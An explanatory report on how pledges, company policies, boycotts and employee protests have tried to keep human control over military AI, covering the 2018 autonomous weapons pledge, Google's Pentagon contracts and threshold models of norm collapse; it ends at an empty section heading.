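# Public pledges and organized commitments as stabilizers of human control over AI

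## What is a pledge to keep humans in control of AI, and when can it be said to hold?

In 2018 Google declined to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of its employees protested. In 2026 it agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, despite a protest letter from hundreds of employees (Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

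Like those employees, researchers, companies and whole professions have tried to keep certain decisions in human hands through public promises or organised refusals. Researchers have pledged not to help build autonomous weapons. Some AI companies have published limits on what customers may do with their systems, and the medical profession has long reserved some decisions for licensed people. Many of these commitments cannot be enforced in court. When they work, it is largely because they influence people who never signed anything, so research on how social norms survive and fail is directly relevant to them.

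### The basic terms

A norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches, such as not smoking around other people indoors. Andrighetto and Vriens (2022), in *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, distinguish two beliefs that support a norm. One is that enough people in the community conform, and the other is that enough of them think one ought to conform and may punish those who don't. A smoker who sees everyone else smoking indoors, or who thinks nobody minds, has less reason to go outside. Moral convictions depend less on other people, and someone who refuses to harm an innocent person usually does so without first checking how many others are refusing. An engineer who turns down work on a targeting system might be acting from either motive. Observers can't tell which until colleagues start accepting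 such work, because a refusal based on a norm depends partly on what others do.

With a human in the loop, a system cannot carry out a given decision until a person approves it. For example, software might mark a truck in drone footage as a probable missile launcher, but nothing fires until an officer authorises the strike. A ship's close-in defence gun, by contrast, detects an incoming missile and shoots at it while an operator watches and can cancel. The easiest way to tell approval from supervision is to ask what happens if the person does nothing, because the strike would not take place but the gun would still fire.

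The quality of supervision therefore depends on the supervisor's time and knowledge. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that militaries may have to design and use such systems at human speed, and that the user must understand both the weapon and the place where it operates. Approval can also become meaningless if an officer clicks through a list of targets faster than anyone could read it.

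A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. The ship's gun meets that definition even though a person supervises it. So does a landmine, which needs no AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists landmines as an unsophisticated example in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy, uses much the same definition and, as DefenseScoop (2023) noted, explicitly includes operator-supervised weapons. But Just Security points out that the term has no settled meaning and that different groups define it differently.

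The ICRC's paper excludes from its scope computer tools that help a person decide. If a pledge has the same scope, an engineer could promise never to work on autonomous weapons and keep that promise while spending a whole career on software that ranks targets for officers who nearly always accept the top suggestion.

A committed group is a set of people or organisations that keep to one position whatever others do. Employees who would quit rather than work on a targeting system, even if they were the last to object, defend an existing norm. The Pentagon has been a challenger, insisting that AI suppliers accept an any-lawful-use clause, which lets a government use an AI system for every purpose the law allows. Most research on committed minorities concerns challengers. Andrighetto and Vriens describe people who break an old norm repeatedly until others begin to doubt it. People committed to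 a pledge to keep humans in control are defenders, so they have to stop that process.

A tipping point is the level of support or pressure at which a small further change makes most people switch behaviour. For example, when a few people in a theatre stand to applaud, the rest may stay seated until one more row gets up and sitting starts to feel rude. The tipping point is usually well below half the group, though estimates of the committed minority needed range from 3% to 40%.

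### Kinds of commitment

A pledge is a public promise about the signer's own future conduct, whereas a petition asks someone else to act. The *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, does both. Its signers say they will "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons, and they also call on governments to pass laws against them. The same organisation's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), with about 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence but contains no promise about the signer's own work, so a person can sign it and keep working at an AI laboratory without breaking a promise.

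Other commitments bind more people or carry heavier penalties. They also differ in how much the person or body making them really controls.

| Commitment | Whom it binds | What the signer controls | How a breach comes to light | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal pledge | The signer | Their own work and support | Colleagues, publications or a job title give it away | Reputation |
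| Petition | Nobody | The signature | There is nothing to breach | Nothing |
| Refusal to work | The worker who refuses | Their own labour | Colleagues see the person back on the project | Credibility with colleagues |
| Company policy | The company and its staff | Its products, and the wording of the policy | Leaks, press reports, edits to a public page | Angry staff, lost customers |
| Contract clause | Supplier and customer | Whatever the clause lets the supplier inspect or switch off | Audits or usage records, if the supplier has access | Damages or termination, if a court would enforce the clause |
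| Professional rule | Every licensed member, willing or not | Their own approval or signature | Complaints, inspections, lawsuits | A fine or the licence to practise |
| Law or treaty | Everyone under the law; for a treaty, the states that join | For a state, the text and its exceptions | Courts, inspectors, journalists | Penalties for people and firms; for states, often only diplomatic trouble |

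Keeping a commitment can harm the person or company that keeps it too, often more than breaking it would. The clearest example is refusing to work. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, gave up her job at Google's AI laboratory over its current military contracts. Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, describes fighting the Pentagon deal from the inside before leaving. Each could withhold only their own labour. If the employer hires someone who has no objection, the work continues, despite the worker's sincerity and sacrifice. This is substitution, the replacement of a worker or supplier who refuses with one who accepts. Companies face this threat as well. When Anthropic refused the any-lawful-use clause, its rivals accepted similar terms and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain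 risk.

A company policy covers much more than an individual's promise because it applies to everything the firm sells, but the firm writes the policy and can change it. Nolan recounts that Google published principles ruling out AI for weapons after the 2018 protests, then removed that promise from its public website in February 2025. A company that withdraws a policy before acting against it has not technically breached it. Outsiders can at least notice a change to a public policy, but it is harder for them to learn what happens under a classified contract, where even the staff who build the models may be unable to see how the customer uses them.

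A contract can be stronger than a company's own pledge because the customer signs it too, depending on its wording. Google's 2026 agreement says that the company's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this language places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. A contract can also remove control that the supplier would otherwise have. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud-computing deal that Google and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021, neither company may shut down its services there or deny them to particular government bodies, according to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*. A supplier bound by such terms can still promise responsible use, but it has given up the right to enforce that promise by cutting off service.

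Unlike everything above them in the table, professional rules and laws bind people who disagree with them. Where the rules require a doctor to sign each prescription, even a doctor who thinks software writes them perfectly well has to sign. Every qualified replacement is under the same rule, which makes substitution much harder. States have also adopted binding rules for some weapons. The ICRC cites the bans on anti-personnel landmines and on blinding lasers, which were banned before armies had made wide use of them. Government rules can allow exceptions, though. The US directive on autonomous weapons is departmental policy and allows waivers, which is why Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to limit the use of waivers and make its reviews transparent. Officials who grant a waiver in private don't technically break the rule, but the public can't tell that it has been set aside.

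### Why a norm can collapse all at once

In a hypothetical case, ten engineers at ten rival firms all refuse to deliver a targeting system unless it requires a person to approve every strike. They have signed nothing, and each keeps to the rule only while enough of the others do, because a firm that holds out alone loses the business.

Ten people, A to J, are following a rule. A will follow it until someone makes a good enough offer. B will follow it only if all nine others do, C needs at least eight others, D needs seven, and so on down to J, who needs one. Everyone's condition is met until A gets the offer and takes it. B then has only eight others, so B stops. That leaves C with seven, so C stops too, and the same thing happens down the line to J. Nobody follows the rule anymore, although the other nine would have kept following it if A had.

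If B needs eight others instead of nine, B still has enough after A leaves and stays. All nine remaining engineers go on complying. The two groups behaved identically before A's offer, and their members were almost equally demanding on average. But if any one of the nine in the second group later drops out for good, the rest follow.

The example is a smaller, reversed version of one that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978 about crowds joining a riot. In the version restated in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020), one person in a crowd of 100 riots unprompted, the next joins after seeing one rioter, the next after seeing two, and so on until all 100 take part. If the person who needed to see one rioter is replaced by someone who needs to see two, only the first person riots. Macy and Evtushenko then let people behave slightly at random,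 as real people do. This made the outcome far less sensitive to a single gap in the chain, but it also meant that riots could start in crowds that had looked too reluctant. The second result is worrying for a norm, because a few careless or half-meant breaches can keep a collapse going past a gap that would otherwise have stopped it.

These models also assume that people can see how many others comply. When military contracts are secret, people mostly can't, and have to rely on announcements, leaks and rumour. A breach may therefore change nobody's behaviour while it stays hidden, even for years, and then shift everyone's expectations within a week of being widely publicised. Andrighetto and Vriens note that new public information can erode a norm quickly, and that even slight erosion may be enough if it takes expectations below the tipping point.

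### Holding and postponing

A committed group holds a norm if uncommitted people keep following it for as long as the pressure lasts. The group postpones collapse if those people abandon the norm later than they would have without the group.

The ten engineers show why the test concerns people who have made no commitment. In the first group, A's departure led everyone else to leave. If J had made a binding promise to comply no matter what, the other nine would still leave, and J would be keeping the promise alone after the norm had collapsed. If D had made the promise instead, A, B and C would still leave, but D would stay. E would then have the six others E needs, and the collapse would stop with seven people complying, six of whom never promised anything. D's promise alone would preserve the norm because of D's place in the order in which people leave.

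Then a second offer arrives, and J accepts it. E is now one person short of the number E needs and stops, F follows, and soon D is alone too. D only postponed the collapse. Someone who looked in between the two offers would have seen a norm under pressure, a committed defender, and six other people behaving well. A norm that was going to last would have looked the same. Google's promise not to build AI for weapons stood for more than six years, and in January 2025, just before it ended, an observer could have cited those years as evidence of its strength.

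The problem is worse when people hide what they want. In Kuran's model of revolutions (*Sparks and prairie fires*, 1989), each person weighs the rewards of publicly backing a side, which grow with the number already on it, against the discomfort of hiding a private opinion. While the opposition looks weak, people who dislike the government keep quiet, and everyone overestimates the government's support. Sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study judged the Shah's position very secure. In *Now out of Never* (1991), on the East European revolutions of 1989, Kuran argues that this kind of silence gave governments an "aura of invincibility" until people spoke out. In *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?*, Lustick and Miodownik (2019) extend the idea to institutions in general, which they treat as stabilised expectations that can be reliable and still collapse suddenly.

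An AI executive who dislikes a limit on military use risks angering staff and customers by saying so. That is a milder threat than dissidents face under a dictatorship, but it still gives the executive a reason to keep quiet until a competitor moves first. Public endorsements of the same limit by several companies are therefore weak evidence of how many would keep it once one company dropped it.

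A pledge may also survive because nobody ever pressured its signers to break it. If a researcher promises not to build autonomous weapons and nobody ever asks them to build one, the promise has neither upheld a norm nor delayed anything. Signature counts don't settle whether a pledge holds, because most signers already agreed with it. Better evidence comes from how people and firms that never signed respond when a customer offers substantial money to remove the human approval step, and from whether similar firms with no committed group nearby remove it sooner.

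## What did the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons promise, and have its signatories kept it?

Events in 2026 tested whether signatories would keep the 2018 Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge. In January the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for software to command drone swarms, and over the following months it pressed AI companies to drop their limits on military use. Several of the pledge's best-known signatories owned, ran or worked for companies involved, but whether they broke the pledge depends on what it committed them to.

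### What the signers promised

The signers start from the principle that "the decision to take a human life should never be delegated to a machine". The word "never" rules out an autonomous weapon even if trials showed that it killed fewer civilians than soldiers do in the same situation.

The signatories' moral objection is that if a machine decides to kill, the blame falls on people who didn't make the decision, or on nobody. A commander who orders an unlawful strike can stand trial for it. But if the commander only switched on the weapon, they can say that the software chose the target, and the programmer can say that nobody could have foreseen the choice. A law that held commanders liable for everything their weapons do would meet part of this objection, though it wouldn't satisfy signatories who think delegating the decision to kill is itself wrong.

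The signers also argue that autonomous weapons would make killing easier, less risky and harder to trace, which would suit oppressive governments, especially those with large surveillance systems. They warn that a single group acting alone could start an arms race that the world has no means of managing. Opponents can reply that if one defector is enough to start the race, researchers who abstain may only ensure that their own country starts late. The signers' answer is to call on governments to adopt international laws against these weapons, because laws would bind the defector too.

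The signers promise neither to take part in nor to support work on lethal autonomous weapons, as a stopgap because the laws don't exist yet. Taking part is fairly easy to recognise. An engineer who writes the code that picks a target, for example, is plainly doing it. Support is much vaguer, and the pledge doesn't define it. It might cover selling computing power to an arms maker, or training a general-purpose model that an army later builds into a weapon. A very literal reading would even include paying taxes to a government that buys such weapons, though presumably nobody meant that.

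The launch announcement, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018), limits the pledge to weapons that can identify, target and kill a person with no human in the loop. It excludes drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles is an autonomous weapon under the American directive, but the pledge as its organisers explained it does not cover such a gun. The exclusion appears only in the announcement, so signers who read only the pledge may have thought they were promising more.

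The 2018 pledge required much more of its signers than two earlier open letters, which were petitions with no promise about the signers' own work. In 2015 thousands of researchers called for a ban on autonomous weapons, and in 2017 more than 100 roboticists and AI researchers, including Elon Musk and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, urged the United Nations to act (Meyer, 2018, *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone*). Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, described the 2018 pledge as a shift "from talk to action".

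The pledge was voluntary. Its text provides for no monitoring or penalties, and it has no expiry date or withdrawal procedure. A signer who has changed their mind can announce it or stop mentioning the pledge.

### How much of the field signed

At the launch in July 2018, Conn counted over 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries as signatories. By August 2026, the counter on the Future of Life Institute's page stood at 5,218. If that figure includes organisations, 2,560 signatures, or 49%, date from the first six weeks after the text was published in June 2018. The rest came over the next eight years, while the AI industry grew enormously. The same institute's superintelligence petition has collected about 26 times as many names.

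The share of AI workers this represents depends on who counts as an AI worker. The conference where Tegmark announced the pledge drew over 5,000 researchers, and 2,400 signers would be 48% of 5,000, but that overstates the share because the signers came from all over the world and many were not at the conference. The 2026 total would be 5.2% of a hypothetical workforce of 100,000 and 0.5% of a workforce of one million. It would reach 3%, the lowest estimate of the committed minority that can tip a group, only if the workforce were no larger than about 174,000.

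Even these percentages are too high, because many signers don't work in AI. The organisations on the list include the Sisters of St. Francis, the Colombian Campaign to Ban Land Mines and Solarcentury, a solar energy company. An arms maker is very unlikely to ask any of them to build a weapon. A signature also doesn't show that someone would keep the promise regardless of what others did.

### The best-known signatories in 2026

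The table separates each signer's own promise from the conduct of employers and companies that never signed.

| Signatory | Who made the promise | Standing by December 2026 | What would settle the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Musk personally; SpaceX and xAI did not sign | Strained, and the closest to broken | Whether his companies' swarm software chooses targets without approval |
| Google DeepMind | The laboratory; its parent, Google, did not sign | Strained by the Pentagon contract, consistent with the pledge in the drone contest | What the military does with Gemini on classified networks |
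| Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg | Each personally | Strained | The same information, or an explanation from either of them |
| Jeff Dean | Dean personally | Strained until he left Google in August 2026, untested since | His reasons for leaving |
| Stuart Russell | Russell personally | Kept, as far as anyone has reported | An offer of weapons work |
| Clearpath Robotics | The company | Untested | An order for an autonomous weapon |
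| University College London, Mila, the Vector Institute | The institutions | Untestable in practice | A full list of their defence projects |

Of the signatories, Musk has the longest public record of opposing these weapons and the most direct conflict with that record. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (February 2026) reported that SpaceX and its AI subsidiary, xAI, had entered the drone-swarm contest. Musk controls both companies, so he can't easily attribute the decision to an employer, as a staff scientist might.

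His best defence is the contest's purpose. The Defense Innovation Unit's announcement, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), describes software that turns a commander's spoken or typed intent into instructions for a fleet of autonomous vehicles. One official said the work would directly affect the fleet's "lethality", while another called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why. The work has five phases, and according to DroneDJ (2026) the later ones include "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination".

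A person has made the decision if an operator picks out a particular truck for the drones to attack, but if the operator tells the swarm to clear a ridge and the software selects the targets, the software has chosen who dies, even though a person gave the order. The announcement promises that the commander will understand the system, which is a weaker condition than approving each attack. Tangermann, in *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms*, treats the bid as a plain reversal of Musk's position. That goes a little beyond the public facts, but the finished product would need a very careful design to be compatible with the pledge he signed.

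Google withdrew from the same contest on February 11, a few weeks after submitting a successful proposal. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cited records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. This is the best evidence that an organisation connected to the pledge turned down weapons work when money was available. However, no report links the review to the pledge, and Google had chosen to submit a proposal. The Pentagon still had other bidders, because xAI, Palantir and OpenAI had also advanced, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

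Google's agreement to supply Gemini for any lawful military purpose, which became public in April, is a harder case. Google never signed the pledge, but the laboratory that builds Gemini and several of its leaders did. Turner rejects the defence of those who stayed that failing to prohibit autonomous weapons is different from supporting them. Turner argues that the customer openly wants such weapons and asked for more money for them in 2026 than for the US Marines. Google gave up its power to restrict how the customer uses the model, and the signers chose to keep improving it.

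The argument is persuasive about the word "support", at least for executives with some influence over the contract. Selling trucks to an army doesn't usually make someone a supporter of landmines, but it does if the seller knows the army wants to lay mines from the trucks and agrees not to object. The argument is less persuasive about the word "participate", because no public evidence shows that Gemini selects targets in any weapon. Turner suggests that a signer in this position should explain how staying fits the pledge, renounce the pledge openly, or quit.

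Dean, then Google's chief scientist, did more in public than the other executives. He restated his pledge on social media and signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. He stayed at Google for 100 days after the press reported the contract, then left in August to found a company called Discovery Loop. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reported that he left on good terms and that Google was investing in the venture. Turner credits him with honouring the pledge by leaving, but acknowledges that no public information connects his departure to the contract. Ambition might have led him to leave even if he had never signed. Hassabis gave up running DeepMind on the same day, but he became its chairman and chief scientist of Google's parent company, so his position is still as hard to reconcile with his signature.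 *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) traces the upheaval at the laboratory to causes unrelated to weapons.

Turner also criticises Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who spent a decade campaigning against autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Russell called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an "extortion racket" at a conference, but neither he nor the association he leads issued the statement Turner had asked for. That may have been a missed opportunity, but it didn't breach the pledge, because signers promised to keep out of certain work themselves, not to speak up when somebody else came under pressure. Speaking up probably does more to protect a norm under attack than another professor declining to build weapons.

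Companies and universities further down the list are even harder to assess. Ryan Gariepy, a founder of the autonomous vehicle maker Clearpath Robotics, strongly denounced lethal autonomous weapons at the pledge's launch, but no customer is known to have asked the company for one. University College London signed as an institution, and it is unclear from the text what that means for a professor there who accepts defence funding and may never have heard of the pledge.

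### Work that falls outside the promise

A signatory can do a lot of work for a military that wants autonomous weapons without clearly breaking the pledge. The pledge doesn't cover software that ranks targets for an officer, and it arguably doesn't cover a general-purpose model like Gemini, which can both summarise documents and analyse drone footage.

The pledge also leaves a gap for signatories that supply only components. OpenAI, which did not sign the pledge, limited its part in the swarm contest to voice control, according to The Decoder. A signatory could do the same and say that software that turns speech into commands is not a weapon. Teams that supply navigation or image recognition could say the same about their work. Their combined work might produce a swarm that hunts people on its own, even though none of the teams thinks it built one.

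The pledge doesn't define "without human intervention", so even a hurried click of approval could count as intervention. Campaigners often ask for "meaningful human control" instead, which at least gives them a basis for objecting when approval is a formality.

### The KAIST boycott

That phrase was central to a boycott that began three months before the pledge launched. The Korea Times (2018) reported in February that KAIST, a leading South Korean university, was opening an AI weapons centre with the arms company Hanwha, with 25 KAIST researchers taking part. Its planned work included an AI-based command system and software for unmanned submarines. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who later helped organise the pledge, recruited more than 50 researchers from 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, to join the boycott.

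In a letter published on April 4, the boycotters said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or contribute to its projects until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The president did so almost immediately, and they called off the boycott on April 9 (Conn, 2018, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*).

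The KAIST boycott worked much faster than the pledge could have. The boycotters had a single named target and a stated condition for stopping. KAIST also couldn't replace the goodwill of Hinton, Bengio and Russell, whereas an arms company that loses one engineer can hire another.

The boycott's effect inside the laboratory is much less certain. According to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*, KAIST's president denied that the university had ever intended to build such weapons and described the centre's work as logistics, unmanned navigation and pilot training. The boycott may have changed KAIST's plans, or it may only have led the university to state publicly what they already were. Walsh had no doubts about the boycott's value, and told New Atlas (2018) that KAIST had done "the right thing".

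KAIST's military work has since grown. In 2023 it opened a centre with Hanwha Aerospace to help unmanned military vehicles navigate rough ground (Kim, 2023, *Hanwha Aerospace, KAIST to jointly develop off-road self-driving techs*). In July 2025 it agreed to set up another with the missile maker LIG Nex1. The two were already working together on swarm systems, including joint combat by crewed and uncrewed units, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST and LIG Nex1 to Collaborate*. This work is compatible with the 2018 assurance if people keep meaningful control of the weapons. Outsiders have no good way to check whether they do, because the boycotters asked for a promise and not for inspections.

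### The robot makers' promise

In October 2022, the robotics companies Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree pledged not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, or to support others in doing so, Fortune (2022) reported. The pledge covers armed robots whether or not a human approves each shot, so a photograph of a robot dog with a rifle on its back could test it. The companies made an exception for existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. They also said they would take steps to stop customers arming the robots, though ZME Science noted that they hadn't worked out how.

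In May 2024, Chinese state television showed Unitree's B1 robots carrying assault rifles in a joint exercise with Cambodian forces, according to War on the Rocks. Kharon, a firm that researches security risks, reports that a Chinese soldier told the broadcaster such a robot could replace people in reconnaissance and strikes. The footage doesn't show who attached the rifles. Unitree held over 60% of the world market for four-legged robots by 2023 and sells some models on Amazon, so an army could easily get its robots without the company's help.

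Unitree may therefore have kept its promise not to arm its robots, but it is less likely to have kept its promise not to support others in arming them. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) lists two Chinese universities known for weapons research among Unitree's customers. A company that took the pledge seriously could have protested about the footage or cut off whoever supplied the robots, but an expert quoted by Kharon pointed out that Chinese rules would make it illegal for Unitree to disclose what it knew about the army's use of them. Martina reported for Reuters in August 2026 that the designs for Unitree's most successful robot dogs drew on research funded by the US military, so even these general-purpose robots do not have a purely civilian origin.

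The public learned about the armed robots within two years because the evidence was on television, but the other five signatories still had no way to make Unitree respond. Making a promise easier to check helps enforce it only if someone is able and willing to act on the result.

### The case for stigma and law

Supporters of the 2018 pledge can accept all this and still think it was worth signing. At the launch, Tegmark said AI could do great good "if we stigmatize and prevent its abuse", and compared autonomous weapons to bioweapons. On this view, the pledge matters most for its effect on people who never signed it. If building these weapons becomes shameful, engineers avoid the work, companies have to pay more for staff, and officials have to justify themselves.

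There are some signs of this. KAIST hurried to deny any interest in killer robots, and the Pentagon stressed the human decision-maker in its own contest announcement. Turner could press Dean to act partly because Dean's name was on a public list. But when Google withdrew from the swarm contest after an ethics review, it officially blamed a lack of "resourcing", as The Next Web noted. If Google had expected moral credit for leaving, it would have mentioned its ethics. It may have kept quiet to avoid offending a customer with whom it had other business, in which case it cared more about that customer's displeasure than about public approval.

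Better evidence of stigma would be higher pay for autonomous-weapons jobs than for similar work, or internal records in which companies that never signed cite the pledge as a reason for turning down a contract. Researchers could also compare how signatories and similar non-signatories respond to the same contract. The swarm contest allows a crude version of that comparison, which shows no pattern. The company whose AI laboratory had signed withdrew, while the company whose owner had signed stayed in.

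The legal argument is closer to what the signers wrote, since they described their promise as filling in for missing laws. In February 2026, after the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, Tegmark said that safety and basic rights must not depend on a company's internal policy and called on lawmakers to put the limits into law. The number of countries endorsing a ban rose from 26 at the launch to 30 on the pledge's current page, but according to that page, those endorsements are independent of the pledge. Crediting the pledge with any of them would require evidence such as delegates citing it or a government changing its position after signatories lobbied it.

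Turner thinks a pledge like this can also do harm. Turner argues that when signers stay at a company that sells unrestricted AI to a military seeking autonomous weapons, everyone who negotiates with them learns that they won't act even when their clearest limit is at stake, so their next promise is less credible. The damage would be greatest for the few signers whose departure the company fears, because only their promises gave it a reason to hesitate.

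## When have employee protests stopped military AI work?

Employees can pressure a company more directly than people who sign a public pledge, because they can stop doing its work. Their clearest success against a military AI contract is still the 2018 protest at Google over Project Maven, a programme for analysing drone footage.

### Project Maven and Google's AI principles

The Pentagon set up Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. The software marked objects such as vehicles and people in the footage for analysts to examine more closely. A person still decided what to do next, so Maven was not an autonomous weapon. But the analysis fed into the military's process for choosing targets, as Nolan notes, and many Google employees did not want to contribute to it.

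Gizmodo revealed Google's role in March 2018. Within weeks, thousands of employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and to promise the company would never build warfare technology. About 4,000 eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned. On June 1, the head of Google's cloud business told staff the company would not seek a new contract when the current one ran out in 2019.

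Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported 85,050 employees at the end of March 2018, so the signers were about 4.7% of the workforce. A company that size can easily replace a dozen people, so its managers had more reason to worry about further departures and how the publicity would affect hiring. Giving in also cost Google little money. Press reports put the contract's value at around $9 million, though internal emails suggested that executives hoped for much more later. Google could also let the contract expire without breaking its word to the customer.

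A week later Google published its AI principles, with a section headed "Applications we will not pursue". It ruled out weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violates international norms. The signers had asked for more. Software that marks trucks in drone footage is arguably meant mainly to analyse video, so Google might have been able to take on another project like Maven without breaking its principles. Still, Turner credits the principles with Google's withdrawal later that year from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, although Google also said it lacked some of the required certifications.

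The Pentagon found other suppliers. Palantir now sells Maven, and the US military has used it, with support from Anthropic's Claude model, to select targets in the Iran war, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. Employees who wanted to keep their own work out of drone targeting succeeded, at least for some years, but their protest did not keep AI out of targeting altogether.

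### From the lost promise to the 2026 contract

On February 4, 2025, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, co-authored the post announcing that Google had revised its principles. The revision removed the list of forbidden applications. According to Turner, Google now asks instead whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Hassabis later insisted to staff that the principles hadn't changed. Turner replies that a company commits to a principle in advance so that it can't talk itself out of it later. Outsiders also can no longer check a contract against a list, because the new test depends on how Google's own managers weigh benefits and harms.

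The change mattered little in practice until early 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on military use. The Decoder reported that more than 900 Google employees publicly urged their company to back those limits. Turner, then a DeepMind researcher, doubted that the number of employees would sway Pichai and thought a handful who were very hard to replace might have more influence. Turner and a few friends wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, in a petition that gathered about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research division in a day or two.

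Turner also persuaded several senior employees to signal that they would take a firm stand if Dean did. This was a conditional commitment, a promise that binds only if enough others make and keep the same promise, and it depended entirely on Dean acting first. Dean publicly supported Anthropic, but there is no sign that he threatened to leave over Google's own contract, so the employees' condition was not met.

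The staff campaign did affect how the Pentagon saw Google. In March the New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract after the 2018 protests. They were also worried by a legal brief that Dean and other researchers at Google and OpenAI had just signed in support of Anthropic. But these doubts also worked against the protesters, because they left Google with more to prove than its rivals and so gave it a reason to accept terms generous to the Pentagon.

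Throughout March, senior managers assured Turner that Google would never accept an any-lawful-use clause. On April 27, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work, because Google's staff could not see what the military did with a model on a secret network. Google signed the contract the same day.

Under the agreement, Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. A Google spokesperson called the deal an extension of one made the previous November, and repeated that AI should not be used for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Amos Toh of New York University's Brennan Center pointed out that this phrase doesn't necessarily require a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire.

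The number of signatures grew to around 1,000, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan. Alphabet had about 190,000 employees in the autumn of 2025, so the signers were about 0.3% of staff on the day of the deal and 0.5% a little later. To match the share of the workforce that signed in 2018, the letter would have needed nearly 9,000 signatures. But many signers worked at DeepMind, so they were probably a much larger share of the people who build Gemini.

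### How other protests fared

In April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, the company's cloud contract with Israel. Google had some of them arrested and, by the organisers' count, fired about 50 people. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the office was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". Google had agreed not to cut off its services, so it could not have met the protesters' demand without breaking the contract.

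Microsoft employees had more success in 2025. They had spent months disrupting company events to demand that Microsoft end all work for the Israeli military, and Microsoft had dismissed several of them. Then in August the Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Later that month, protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. In September, Smith announced that the company had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

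Smith credited the Guardian's reporting. The protests may have made the story harder to ignore, but the reporters supplied evidence the protesters had lacked, showing that one customer was breaking Microsoft's existing rule against mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft enforced that rule but didn't end every contract with the Israeli military, which would have been a far larger concession. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move its data to Amazon.

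| Protest | Demand | Tactic | Result | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract and never build warfare technology | Letter and resignations | Google let the contract lapse and published limits | The weapons limit lasted until February 2025 |
| Project Nimbus, 2024 | End the contract with Israel | Sit-ins | Dismissals, and the contract went on | Nothing to last |
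| Microsoft, 2025 | End all work for the Israeli military | Disruption and sit-ins, alongside press reports | Microsoft cut some services to one unit | The unit reportedly planned to use another supplier |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Google and OpenAI should refuse the terms Anthropic refused | Joint letter by staff of both companies | Both companies signed contracts | Nothing to last |
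| Court brief for Anthropic, March 2026 | The court should side with Anthropic | Legal argument by staff of rival companies | Some Pentagon officials became warier of Google | Google signed seven weeks later |
| Letter to Pichai, April 2026 | Refuse all classified work | Letter | Google signed the same day | Nothing to last |

The letter "We Will Not Be Divided" was meant to address the problem of the ten engineers, each of whom holds out only while enough of the others do. Its signers argued that the Pentagon was playing on each company's fear that the other would give in, which works only while nobody knows where the others stand. Employees at both companies could see from the letter how many of their counterparts agreed with them, but not what the other company's executives would do. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days.

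In July 2026 a group of AI workers petitioned governments for regulation instead. A law would bind rival companies too, but a government doesn't depend on these workers the way their employers do, so it can ignore them more easily.

### Why protest had less effect in 2026

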